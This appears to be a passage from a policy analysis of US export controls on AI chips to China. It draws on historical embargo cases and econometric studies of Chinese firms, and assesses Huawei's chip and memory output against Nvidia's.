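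Other evidence suggests that American leverage is also shrinking. Martín Espejo counts the restrictions that Pax Silica members have placed on China since 2017 and China's subsidies to the same industries over that period. He finds that each marked tightening coincided with a new wave of subsidies, though he says the timing does not prove that the restrictions caused them. He also counts only the number of subsidies, and does not measure how much China spent or whether the money produced competitive chips.

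ASML's managers say that further controls would speed up China's development of rival tools, as Zhang (2026) reports in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. They have an interest in saying so, but they also know the Chinese market well. In the same week, ASML's chief executive said that Chinese demand for chipmaking equipment remained strong and that factory construction would support it in 2027 and beyond. Chinese chipmakers are evidently expanding, but they still want foreign tools.

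One of Camba's arguments has weakened since he made it in January 2026. He expected Chinese purchases of permitted chips to help pay for the next generation of American chips and so keep China dependent. But by late April, Nvidia had earned nothing from licensed H200 sales to China. American chips will probably keep improving anyway, because customers elsewhere are paying for the research. Camba also acknowledges that the controls depend on allied coordination, which the Dutch response to the MATCH Act puts in doubt.

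Longer-lasting leverage matters less if the other side's measures take effect first. A shortage of magnets closed a Ford plant within weeks of China's new licensing rules in 2025. China's existing lithography machines, by contrast, would run for a year or more without servicing. American and allied buyers have some time because of their stockpiles. Camba reports that the US defence stockpile could sustain some weapons production for several months, and that the carmakers Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply. If both sides cut off everything at once, many American manufacturers would run short before Chinese chip factories lost much output, and Washington would come under pressure to settle early.

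The two governments may also not have until the 2030s to find out who was right. If transformative AI arrives in the next two or three years, most of the new rare-earth plants will still be unfinished, and China would keep much of its mineral leverage while chip controls are most valuable.

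## Using past embargoes and export controls as evidence

The chip controls are only four years old, so nobody can yet observe their effect on American market share over a decade. An assessor can check a forecast against older controls whose long-term effects can already be observed, just as models of a supply cut-off were checked against Germany's loss of Russian gas. This works only if the older case resembles the chip controls in the respects that determine the outcome.

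### Choosing a comparable case

The first feature to compare between a past embargo and chip controls is the controlling countries' combined share of the target's supply. Even a large share gives them little power if other countries sell much the same good. Argentine wheat can replace Kansas wheat far more easily than a Huawei chip can replace an Nvidia chip. The comparison therefore also has to cover what substitutes the target can get and whether allies who could supply them joined the controls.

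Whether a control succeeds also depends on its aim. A control meant to change a government's policy fails if the government doesn't give way, however much it suffers, but one meant to deny a capability can succeed without any concession.

The last feature is the time the target has to adjust. *The Economics of Export Embargoes* (1987), a book about the American grain embargo, finds that an embargo's success depends partly on how long it is expected to last. A target that expects a short embargo can draw on its stocks, while a target that expects a long one has reason to pay for new suppliers. Early warning also helps the target, and Itskhoki and Ribakova argue that it helped Russia between 2014 and 2022.

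An assessor should compare these features before looking at how the past case turned out. Otherwise it is easy to choose a case because its outcome supports the conclusion they want.

### The grain embargo of 1980

On 4 January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter stopped grain shipments beyond the 8 million tonnes a year that an earlier agreement allowed. The United States seemed to be in a strong position. It had supplied 74% of Soviet grain imports in 1978–79, according to GAO's *Lessons To Be Learned From Offsetting The Impact Of The Soviet Grain* (1981).

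The grain embargo denied the Soviet Union 17 million tonnes, but other suppliers replaced about half of that, according to the CIA's *USSR* (1981). Argentina refused to cooperate. Australia, Canada and the European Community promised to hold their sales to "traditional" levels, but these turned out to be at least as high as in any earlier year. The Soviet Union imported 28 million tonnes instead of the expected 36 million. Its meat production fell by 3%, whereas the CIA had expected no change.

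Even this effect was partly due to logistics. Argentine ports were too shallow for the largest ships, so carrying the same amount of grain took about twice as many ships, which clogged Soviet harbours. The CIA expected imports to recover to 34 million tonnes in the second year even if the embargo continued, with port capacity as the main limit.

The choice of dates can make the grain embargo against the Soviet Union look much leakier than it was. The United States shipped 8.4 million tonnes in the year from October 1979, the period the embargo covered, but about 15 million in the year from July 1979, which includes the summer before the invasion of Afghanistan. The CIA complained that some published reports used the larger figure to show that American sales had far exceeded the limit.

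Taxpayers bore much of the immediate domestic cost. The government bought exporters' undeliverable contracts for $2.4 billion and resold them at a provisional loss of about $475 million, including the cost of delaying deliveries. It also spent $978 million on grain from farmers and grain elevators, though it could later sell that grain. An assessment based only on exports would have missed these costs. Zulauf, Coppess and colleagues (2018), in *U.S. Corn, Soybean, Wheat Exports and USSR Grain Embargo*, report that American exports of corn, soybeans and wheat were 11% to 25% higher in 1979–80 than two years earlier, because traders sent the grain elsewhere.

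The long-term cost is harder to establish. By 1983–84 the American share of world exports had fallen for all three crops. *Embargoes, Surplus Disposal, and U.S. Agriculture*, a report by the Agriculture Department's Economic Research Service, attributes most of the later fall in exports to a strong dollar and slower world growth, and concludes that embargoes did not cause the farm crisis of the 1980s. Zulauf and colleagues are less sure, because American corn and wheat exports had still not clearly passed their early-1980s peaks almost 40 years later.

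One of the other explanations was partly a result of the embargo. To compensate farmers, the government raised the price at which it would lend against their crops, which supported American prices and encouraged farmers abroad to expand. An assessment of a chip control should also count the side effects of any compensation for those it hurts.

### The pipeline sanctions of 1982

In December 1981, after Poland's government imposed martial law, President Ronald Reagan banned American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to those companies' foreign affiliates and to foreign companies that used American patents or licences (Congressional Research Service, *Soviet Pipeline Info Pack*, 1982). One purpose was to stop a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe.

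European industry had a lot to lose. The Congressional Research Service (1982) estimated that equipment orders for this and other Soviet pipelines could total $10 billion to $15 billion in the first half of the 1980s. European governments called the rules "sweeping extensions of US jurisdiction which are unlawful under international law" in the European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R*. The allies defied the controls, according to an American official who worked on energy policy at the time and was interviewed for ADST, an archive of diplomats' oral histories.

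The United States barred a French firm from receiving any American products or technology. Within about a week, Reagan was softening the sanctions to avoid a serious breach with Europe, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. softens ban*. He lifted them in November 1982, and the Soviet Union finished the pipeline.

The 1982 rules relied on the same idea as today's foreign direct product rule. The allies could defy them partly because a French company already had a licence and the ability to make the most important turbine parts. ASML still depends on new American parts, so the Dutch would find the MATCH Act harder to defy. But the pipeline case shows that allied supply isn't necessarily blocked just because an American rule covers it. A forecast made in June 1982 that assumed otherwise would have been wrong by the end of the year.

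### American satellites after 1999

In March 1999 commercial satellites moved from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's stricter rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Congress had ordered the change because it feared that China was gaining missile technology from satellite launches.

American satellite manufacturers then lost a large part of the world market, though estimates of the loss vary widely. *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (Los Angeles Times, 2000) quotes the industry's association as reporting a fall from 75% to 45% in under two years. The Space Review gives a fall from 83% to 50%, and Breaking Defense gives one from about 70% to less than 30% by 2008. CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* cites a starting share of only 63%, for 1996–98. Combining the highest starting figure with the lowest final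 one gives a loss of more than 53 percentage points, compared with 30 from the association's figures.

The market also shrank. World revenue from making satellites fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, according to Via Satellite (2000), which adds that it may be impossible to say how much of the lost share was due to the controls. A rough calculation separates the two effects:

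| | World revenue | US share | US revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $11.8 billion | 75% | $8.9 billion |
| Smaller market, same share | $10 billion | 75% | $7.5 billion |
| Smaller market, smaller share | $10 billion | 45% | $4.5 billion |

The smaller market accounts for about $1.4 billion of the fall and American companies' smaller share of it for $3 billion. These amounts are only illustrative, because the shares and revenues come from slightly different years. The $3 billion includes any share that American companies would have lost without the controls. Their share in the late 1990s was probably unusually high because they were building two large satellite networks, Iridium and Globalstar.

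Buyers' behaviour is the best evidence that the controls mattered. The Space Review reports that after the change, Chinese operators chose no satellites covered by the American rules and bought European ones instead. Some European manufacturers advertised their satellites as free of ITAR parts, which suggests that the rules also put off customers who could legally have bought American. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls who by then led an exporters' lobby, called the lost market share permanent in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011).

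The American rule on overseas data centres could have a similar effect on operators who don't want to report on their customers. But satellite buyers had good European alternatives, while operators who want to avoid American chips have no comparable choice in 2026.

### China's rare-earth restrictions of 2010

In July 2010 China cut its rare-earth export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard boats near disputed islands, and reports soon followed that China had stopped shipments to Japan. The collision can't have caused the quota cut, because the cut came first. Prices of individual rare earths rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level.

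New rare earth mines were slow to help. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Australian company Lynas began production at its Malaysian plant in 2013 and that the owner of California's Mountain Pass mine went bankrupt. Prices fell partly because foreign supply grew a little, but more because China relaxed its restrictions and manufacturers needed less. China dropped its export quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

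Alfaro and colleagues studied how manufacturers reduced their need for rare earths. They measured each industry's exposure by adding up its use of five rare earths, including those in its suppliers' products, and giving more weight to elements that are hard to replace. They used a large language model to find patents for using rare earths more efficiently or replacing them. Outside China, an industry whose exposure was one standard deviation higher produced 7.4% more of these patents after 2010. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster. Neither effect appeared in China.

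This kind of response, in which a shortage changes what people invent, is known as induced innovation or directed technological change. Alfaro and colleagues build on a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu. In its standard form:

Relative efficiency ∝ (relative supply)^(σ − 1)

Relative efficiency is how productively firms use the scarce input compared with other inputs, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between them. If *σ* is 0.5 and supply halves, relative efficiency eventually rises to 0.5^(−0.5), or about 1.4, times its original level. The remaining half is then equivalent to 71% of the original supply. If *σ* is 2, relative efficiency falls by half because inventors focus on improving the other inputs instead. Alfaro and colleagues estimate that *σ* is well below 1 in many of the industries that use rare earths.

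In the paper's model, innovation almost entirely removes the damage that China's rare earth restrictions do to other countries. Without innovation, those countries lose considerably and China gains. But the export estimates compare more exposed industries with less exposed ones, so they don't show that the restrictions raised total exports. For the United States alone, the effect on export growth is not statistically significant. The surge in patents also faded after 2015, and ten years later China could still use its rare earths as leverage.

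China is the target of the controls on AI chips, and its developers have a similar reason to get more out of each chip. But the 7.4% figure can't be assumed to apply to them. Rare earths are a tiny part of most products' cost, while computing power is one of the largest costs of training an AI model, so developers already had strong reasons to save it before the controls.

### Japan's controls on South Korea

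In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each contract to sell South Korea three chipmaking materials: hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide. Japan cited security, but the two governments were also in a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour.

Makioka and Zhang (2023), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, compared Japan's exports of three controlled materials to South Korea with its other exports and with sales to other countries. Exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell by 87.9%, while exports of the other two materials, whose sale Japan soon approved, did not fall significantly. Exports of hydrogen fluoride to the United States rose by 94.6%, and Japan's total production of hydrofluoric acid and semiconductor goods did not visibly decline.

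The picture was very different for individual companies. South Korea had taken more than 90% of Morita Chemical's hydrogen fluoride exports. The company got no permits for six months, and its annual net profit fell by 90%, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Resumed Semiconductor Material Exports, but Korea's Market Share Recovery Remains Difficult*. Doubling its exports to every other country would have replaced only about a ninth of its Korean sales. At its competitor Stella Chemifa, sales fell by 21% in the third quarter of 2019 and operating profit fell by 88%, according to Kwon's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*. Profit can fall much faster than sales when a company still has to pay for its factories and staff.

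Korean buyers did not all come back. Japan's share of South Korean imports changed as follows, according to Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*:

| Material | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32.2% | 7.7% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 42.9% | 33.3% |
| Photoresist | 88.3% | 77.4% |

Japan lifted the controls in March 2023. By another count, its share of Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports was over 40% in 2018 and recovered to only a little over 20% in 2023. Korean companies had learned to make the high-purity product themselves. *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) finds that Korean firms capable of making the restricted materials did not increase their research spending but did add tangible assets such as plant and equipment. They may already have had much of the knowledge and needed only a reason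 to build. An assessor who looks only at Chinese patents or research budgets could miss this kind of substitution.

### CoCom and Soviet computers

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) is the closest precedent for an allied attempt to hold back a rival's computing. It was an informal body through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Its members kept common lists of controlled goods, and any member could veto an exception.

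The Soviet Union fell behind the United States in mainframes, and roughly seven years is a reasonable estimate of the lag in the 1970s. IBM delivered the first of its System/360 computers in 1965. The Soviet bloc decided in the late 1960s to copy them, and its first copies went into production in about 1972. Copies of IBM's next generation followed after a similar lag.

It is much harder to say how many of the seven years were due to CoCom. A country that copies a machine has to wait for the original to appear, so the decision to copy caused some of the delay. Soviet factories also had weak incentives to improve quality or help their customers. In *The Technological Level of Soviet Industry* (1977), Ronald Amann, Julian Cooper and Robert Davies examined a range of industries and found little sign that the gap with the West had narrowed in most of them over the previous 15 to 20 years. Since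 CoCom did not restrict all of those industries equally, the Soviet economic system must explain a good part of the lag.

Comparing Soviet lags across products gives only a guess at CoCom's effect, because nobody has a convincing set of products to match with computers. In principle, if Soviet industry was five years behind in similar products that CoCom left alone and seven years behind in computers, the controls might account for two years. Soviet agents went to great trouble to smuggle the most advanced machines, so the controls probably did make those machines scarcer and more expensive.

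A better-known estimate of the cost to the United States comes from *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), a report by a panel of the US National Academies. It put the direct cost of American national-security export controls in 1985 at $9.3 billion and the job losses at 188,000. Most of that cost came from lost sales to other Western countries, whose companies found American suppliers slow or unreliable, so an estimate that covered only sales to the Soviet bloc would have missed most of it. The total mostly measures lost sales rather than lost profit, so the loss to the economy was smaller.

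### What the large datasets count

Researchers have also coded hundreds of cases and calculated how often sanctions succeed. Itskhoki and Ribakova call *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg, the most comprehensive case-by-case study. Its third edition covers 204 episodes from 1914 to 2000. The researchers gave each episode a score from 1 to 4 for how far the sender got what it wanted and another for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two and counted a result of 9 or more as a success:

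| Aim | Episodes | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Regime change | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Ending a military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weakening military potential | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| All | 204 | 70 | 34% |

The fourth row is nearest to the chip controls, but it includes wartime blockades as well as CoCom.

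The political scientist Robert Pape challenged the success rate in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). In an earlier edition, Hufbauer and colleagues had counted 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape accepted only five, or about 4% of all cases. He argued that force had settled 18 of the others, that the target had never conceded in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three were impossible to judge. Elliott replied that sanctions can contribute to a result without achieving it alone. Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without sanctions. If sanctions weaken an army that then loses a war, Pape attributes the result to the war, while Hufbauer and colleagues may attribute it to both.

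The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data, by Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi, covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, including threats that the sender never carried out. Its success rate is higher if negotiated settlements count as successes.

Neither dataset helps much in estimating the cost to the controlling country. Hufbauer and colleagues rate it as a net gain, little effect, a modest loss or a major loss, while TIES uses minor, major and severe. An assessor can use these categories to test whether costlier sanctions succeed more often, but can't convert them into dollar amounts.

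### The threats that worked

A dataset of imposed sanctions leaves out targets that conceded when threatened, which is a form of selection bias. Suppose governments make 100 threats and 40 targets concede at once. The governments sanction the other 60, and 15 of those later concede. The success rate is 25% for imposed sanctions but 55% for all threats. Daniel Drezner, in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), found that many American disputes over trade, labour and the environment ended at the threat stage.

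The bias can also run in the other direction, because governments quietly drop some threats that fail. If researchers missed another 30 failed threats, the true success rate in the example would be 55 out of 130, or 42%. Itskhoki and Ribakova add that severe sanctions may deter third countries, a benefit that doesn't appear in the target's own record.

This selection effect matters less for a control meant to deny a capability, since the United States did not offer China a way to avoid the rules of October 2022. It matters more for estimates of cost, because governments tend to abandon the controls that would hurt them most, so those that stay in force cost less than average. For example, Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule within weeks, so a later study will find few lost sales from it.

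### Scoring the cases

The table shows how similar each case is to the AI chip controls, from 0 (unlike) to 2 (similar). In the AI chip case, the imposing country and its allies together hold a dominant share of supply, substitutes are poor, allied support is partial, the aim is to deny the target the chips, and the target has several years to adjust. The scores are judgements, and a difference of one point means little.

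| Case | Share | Substitutes | Allies | Aim | Time | Total | Most useful for estimating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–94 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 | Delay to the rival |
| US satellites, 1999 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Long-term loss of market share |
| Chinese rare earths, 2010 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | Induced innovation |
| Japanese materials, 2019 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Losses of individual exporters |
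| Soviet pipeline, 1982 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Allied refusal |
| US grain, 1980 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Replacement by other suppliers |

A case with a high total can still be a poor guide to some terms in the net-benefit sum. CoCom ranks first, but the Soviet Union was never a large customer for Western computers, so the case is little help in estimating what Nvidia could lose in China. None of the six targets could disrupt the controlling country's factories as much as China can by withholding magnets and gallium, so the short record since 2023 is still better evidence about retaliation.

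## Measuring the effect on the rival's firms and chip industry

How long a control delays a rival depends partly on how it affects the rival's companies. They may lose revenue and fall behind, or start inventing replacements for what they can no longer buy. Economists have found both effects among Chinese firms under US controls.

### Goods that BIS controlled in 2007 and goods it left out

In June 2007 BIS restricted sales to China of dual-use goods that could help the Chinese military. The draft rule covered 77 product categories. After companies objected, BIS reviewed each product's military use, the size of US exports and whether other countries sold it, then cut the list to 59 categories.

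Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared two groups of Chinese firms before and after 2007. One group had imported at least one of the 59 controlled products. The comparison group had imported some of the 18 dropped products but none of the 59 controlled ones. Both groups bought specialised goods that BIS had considered controlling, so they are more alike than importers and non-importers would be.

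The rule did reduce trade. Affected firms' imports of controlled goods fell by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% from all countries, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the loss. The other effects were:

| Outcome for affected firms | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patents related to controlled goods | +65.1% |
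| Other patents | +41.6% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |

The table shows total patents rising by a smaller percentage than either of their parts, which is impossible. The percentages are approximate because Liu and colleagues estimated each row separately, on a transformed scale that keeps firms without patents in the sample.

The result for patents is more robust than the one for R&D spending. When Liu and colleagues matched affected firms with others of similar size, growth and research record, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. The number of patents that the Chinese patent office later granted also rose, which makes it less likely that firms were just filing copies of foreign inventions.

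Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods responded more narrowly. Their patents related to those goods rose by 361%, while their other patents did not rise significantly. That increase was only about 0.07 patents per firm a year, from a starting level of about 0.02. Liu and colleagues had to identify the suppliers from tax invoices that begin in 2014. A firm that had tried and failed to make a substitute might no longer have been a supplier by then, so the sample may over-represent firms that succeeded.

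### What happened to firms on the Entity List

In *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) studied firms that BIS had named individually, 182 of which they found in a global patent database. Their main analysis compares firms listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patent records. Listed firms' patent applications fell by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when each patent is weighted by how often later patents cited it.

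The fall came entirely from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. Listed firms without such partners filed more patents overall. The effects also reached unlisted Chinese firms. Those in fields that used the listed firms' technology filed fewer patents, while those in fields that supplied it filed slightly more. The increase fits what Liu and colleagues found for suppliers.

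Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*. They work for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Firms' revenue fell by 58% on average after BIS listed them, relative to comparable firms, while their employment fell by 33% and their total assets by 36%. The loss of revenue grew from 35% in the first year to 82% after five years, although only firms listed before 2020 have five years of data. The firms' solvency did not change significantly, which suggests that they did not become more likely to fail.

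That last result is partly due to the sample. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list had enough data, which had to include at least three years of accounts after the listing, so firms that closed soon after they were listed are missing. Albertson and colleagues also couldn't see whether a listed firm had moved its business to a new, unlisted company. If it had, some of the revenue it appeared to lose had only moved to the new company.

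Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no significant change in R&D spending, using 2015 to 2022 data on manufacturing and information technology companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges. Listed firms' total assets fell by about 6%, though this effect was not significant under an alternative method. Their government subsidies rose by about 23%.

Hayakawa and Yang also suggest why some earlier studies found more innovation at listed firms. Those studies often measured R&D as a share of total assets. A firm that spends $50 million on research and has $1 billion of assets has a ratio of 5%. If its assets shrink by 6% and its research spending stays the same, the ratio rises to 5.3%.

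Huawei's accounts can be misread in a similar way. The company is not in Hayakawa and Yang's sample because it isn't publicly traded, but they report that its R&D spending rose from ¥101.5 billion in 2018, the year before the US added it to the Entity List, to ¥161.5 billion in 2022, or about 12% a year. Between 2015 and 2018 it had grown by about 19% a year, and at that rate it would have reached ¥206 billion in 2022. The rise since 2018 is therefore not evidence that the listing increased Huawei's research, though the slowdown doesn't prove that the listing reduced it, since few companies can keep growing their R&D spending at the earlier rate.

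### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What BIS restricted | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Particular goods, from 2007 | More patents, probably more R&D |
| Cao and colleagues | Particular firms, 2013–19 | Fewer and less-cited patents |
| Albertson and colleagues | Particular firms, 2012–24 data | Much lower revenue, fewer staff |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Particular firms, 2018–22 | No change in R&D, more subsidies |

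The most likely explanation is that a firm on the Entity List can lose sales as well as inputs. An importer affected by the 2007 rule lost some inputs but kept nearly all its sales, so it had both a reason to develop substitutes and the money to do it. A firm on the Entity List can lose American parts, software and research partners at once, and customers may leave because they consider it a risky supplier. If its revenue falls by half, it has much less to spend on research, even if it has a strong reason to develop substitutes.

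Differences in timing explain less of why the studies disagree. Hayakawa and Yang point out that US controls became much tougher after 2018, but also cite studies of listed firms from 1997 to 2021 and from 2007 to 2020 that found more innovation. Cao and colleagues found less innovation in an overlapping period, so the choice of firms and comparison groups must matter too.

Patents are a weak measure of capability. Some are low quality, though that can't explain the fall that Cao and colleagues found, which was larger once they adjusted for quality. Some of the fall in international patents may reflect lost foreign markets, since a firm has little reason to protect an invention where it can't sell it. Patents also don't show whether a firm can manufacture anything, so they can miss responses like that of South Korean firms, which reacted to Japan's 2019 controls by adding plant and equipment,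 not research.

Subsidies complicate all the results. If Beijing supports a firm because BIS listed it, the subsidy is part of the control's effect, but it uses money that could have paid for something else. If Beijing would have supported the firm anyway, a study may wrongly attribute the subsidy's effects to the control. This could have happened after 2007, because China had adopted a national plan in 2006 to promote home-grown technology. Electrical machinery was one of the two largest categories among the controlled goods but not among the dropped ones, so a programme that favoured electronics could explain part of the gap between the two groups.

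The comparison with unlisted firms can also exaggerate the harm to an industry. Suppose two firms each sell $100 million a year, and after BIS lists one of them, $30 million of its business moves to the other. Difference-in-differences gives a loss of 60 percentage points, but the industry's total sales haven't changed. For patents, however, the true effect on listed firms may be larger than the estimated 9.9%, because Cao and colleagues found that unlisted firms in the same fields also filed slightly fewer patents.

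Finally, these results are averages across firms, while China's ability to make AI chips depends on a handful of companies. The average listed firm in the MITRE data had about 640 employees before its listing, so the sample can't include Huawei at its true size. Anyone assessing the chip controls has to look at Huawei and its suppliers directly.

### Huawei's output and sales

Both kinds of control affect Huawei. Chinese developers can't import the best American chips, so they turn to Huawei, much as the 2007 rule led importers to turn to domestic suppliers. But Huawei is also on the Entity List, and it can't have TSMC make its processors or legally buy advanced memory from abroad.

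There is clearly demand for Huawei's AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expected to sell about $12 billion worth of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter averaged more than $12 billion every ten days.

The number of chips is less certain. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Earlier estimates were far lower. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire reports that the US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. But The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* reports that Huawei shipped more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 alone, according to the market researcher IDC. Some of those may have been made earlier, but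 the department's figure was probably much too low. IDC counted 572,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, so Huawei would need to ship over 900,000 in the second half to match Epoch AI's estimate.

Much of this output was made partly in Taiwan. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the 910C, uses two dies, so this was enough for up to 1.5 million chips. Using Huawei's 2025 sales to measure China's self-sufficiency would therefore count Taiwanese production as Chinese.

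SMIC now makes most of the dies for Huawei's Ascend chips. It uses a process roughly equivalent to the one TSMC introduced in 2018, because it can't buy extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend chips, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. SMIC aims to increase its most advanced production fivefold within two years, to 100,000 wafers a month.

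SMIC's overall results are a poor measure of its progress in AI chips. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 91% of it from China. SMIC attributed the better-than-expected result to power-management, controller and specialty memory chips, which go into AI systems but don't do the main computing.

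In Epoch AI's comparison, Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the raw arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100. It does better at running finished models, which also depends on memory and software. In DeepSeek's tests, it reached 30% to 40% of the performance of Nvidia's B200 on that work, according to *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Training is harder, and DeepSeek still relies on Nvidia chips to train large models, according to *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* (2026).

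Software is one reason. Tom's Hardware puts the number of developers for CANN, Huawei's alternative to CUDA, at over four million, but in September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman said its AI chips had 5,270 monthly active developers, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. The larger number presumably includes anyone who ever registered, so the smaller one is a better sign of how much software people are writing.

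### High-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck

Memory currently limits Huawei's output more than the supply of processors does. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. An assessor looking only at Huawei's rising output in 2025 could easily have concluded that the memory control had failed, when it had barely begun to constrain production.

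Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 divides Huawei's chips by the memory they use:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of the chips would use Chinese HBM, and even that estimate may be too high. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. Huawei sells chips with HBM of its own design but doesn't say who manufactures the memory.

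CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, is the country's main hope for producing its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). As little as 20% to 30% of its advanced HBM is usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. At a yield of 25%, CXMT has to process about 2.8 times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same amount of usable memory. The memory shortage has also led Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers to raise their prices by 20% to 50%.

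Chinese memory production should grow quickly. Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its disadvantage would have two parts:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
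| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The last row is the product of the other two. As the memory shortage eases, Huawei's weaker processors become the main problem, because Nvidia's designs improve faster and TSMC can print denser circuits. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

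Epoch AI made these forecasts before Huawei moved up the launch of its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. The earlier launch may matter less than it seems, because the 960DT is twice as powerful as the 950DT but also holds 288 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as the larger version of the 950DT. If memory limits production, Huawei can make only half as many 960DTs as larger 950DTs, and their total computing power would be about the same.

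Huawei plans to release the Ascend 980 in 2029. It should reach about 40% of the speed of Nvidia's 2026 chip, Rubin, in 8-bit arithmetic, but have faster memory. For 2030, Epoch AI considers an optimistic case in which Chinese HBM production grows 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

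### A growing share of the home market and a widening gap

Critics of the controls point to Huawei's growing share of the Chinese market, while defenders point to its tiny output compared with Nvidia's. Both claims are accurate. According to IDC, Nvidia had 34% of AI chip shipments in China in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28%. That autumn, Huawei's managers said Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said earlier in the year that his company's share had "dropped to zero". He may have meant only legal sales of data-centre chips, and IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included smuggled ones.

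A company's market share can rise because it sells more or because its competitors sell less. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44%, from about 1.2 million to 678,000, while Huawei's rose from about 300,000 to 572,000. Counting only these two companies, Huawei's share rose from 20% to 46%. If Huawei had shipped no more chips than the year before, its share would still have risen to 31%. Over two-fifths of the increase therefore came from Nvidia's decline alone.

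Some invented figures, in millions of H100-equivalents, show how Huawei can dominate its home market while falling further behind Nvidia:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's sales, all in China | 0.4 | 0.8 |
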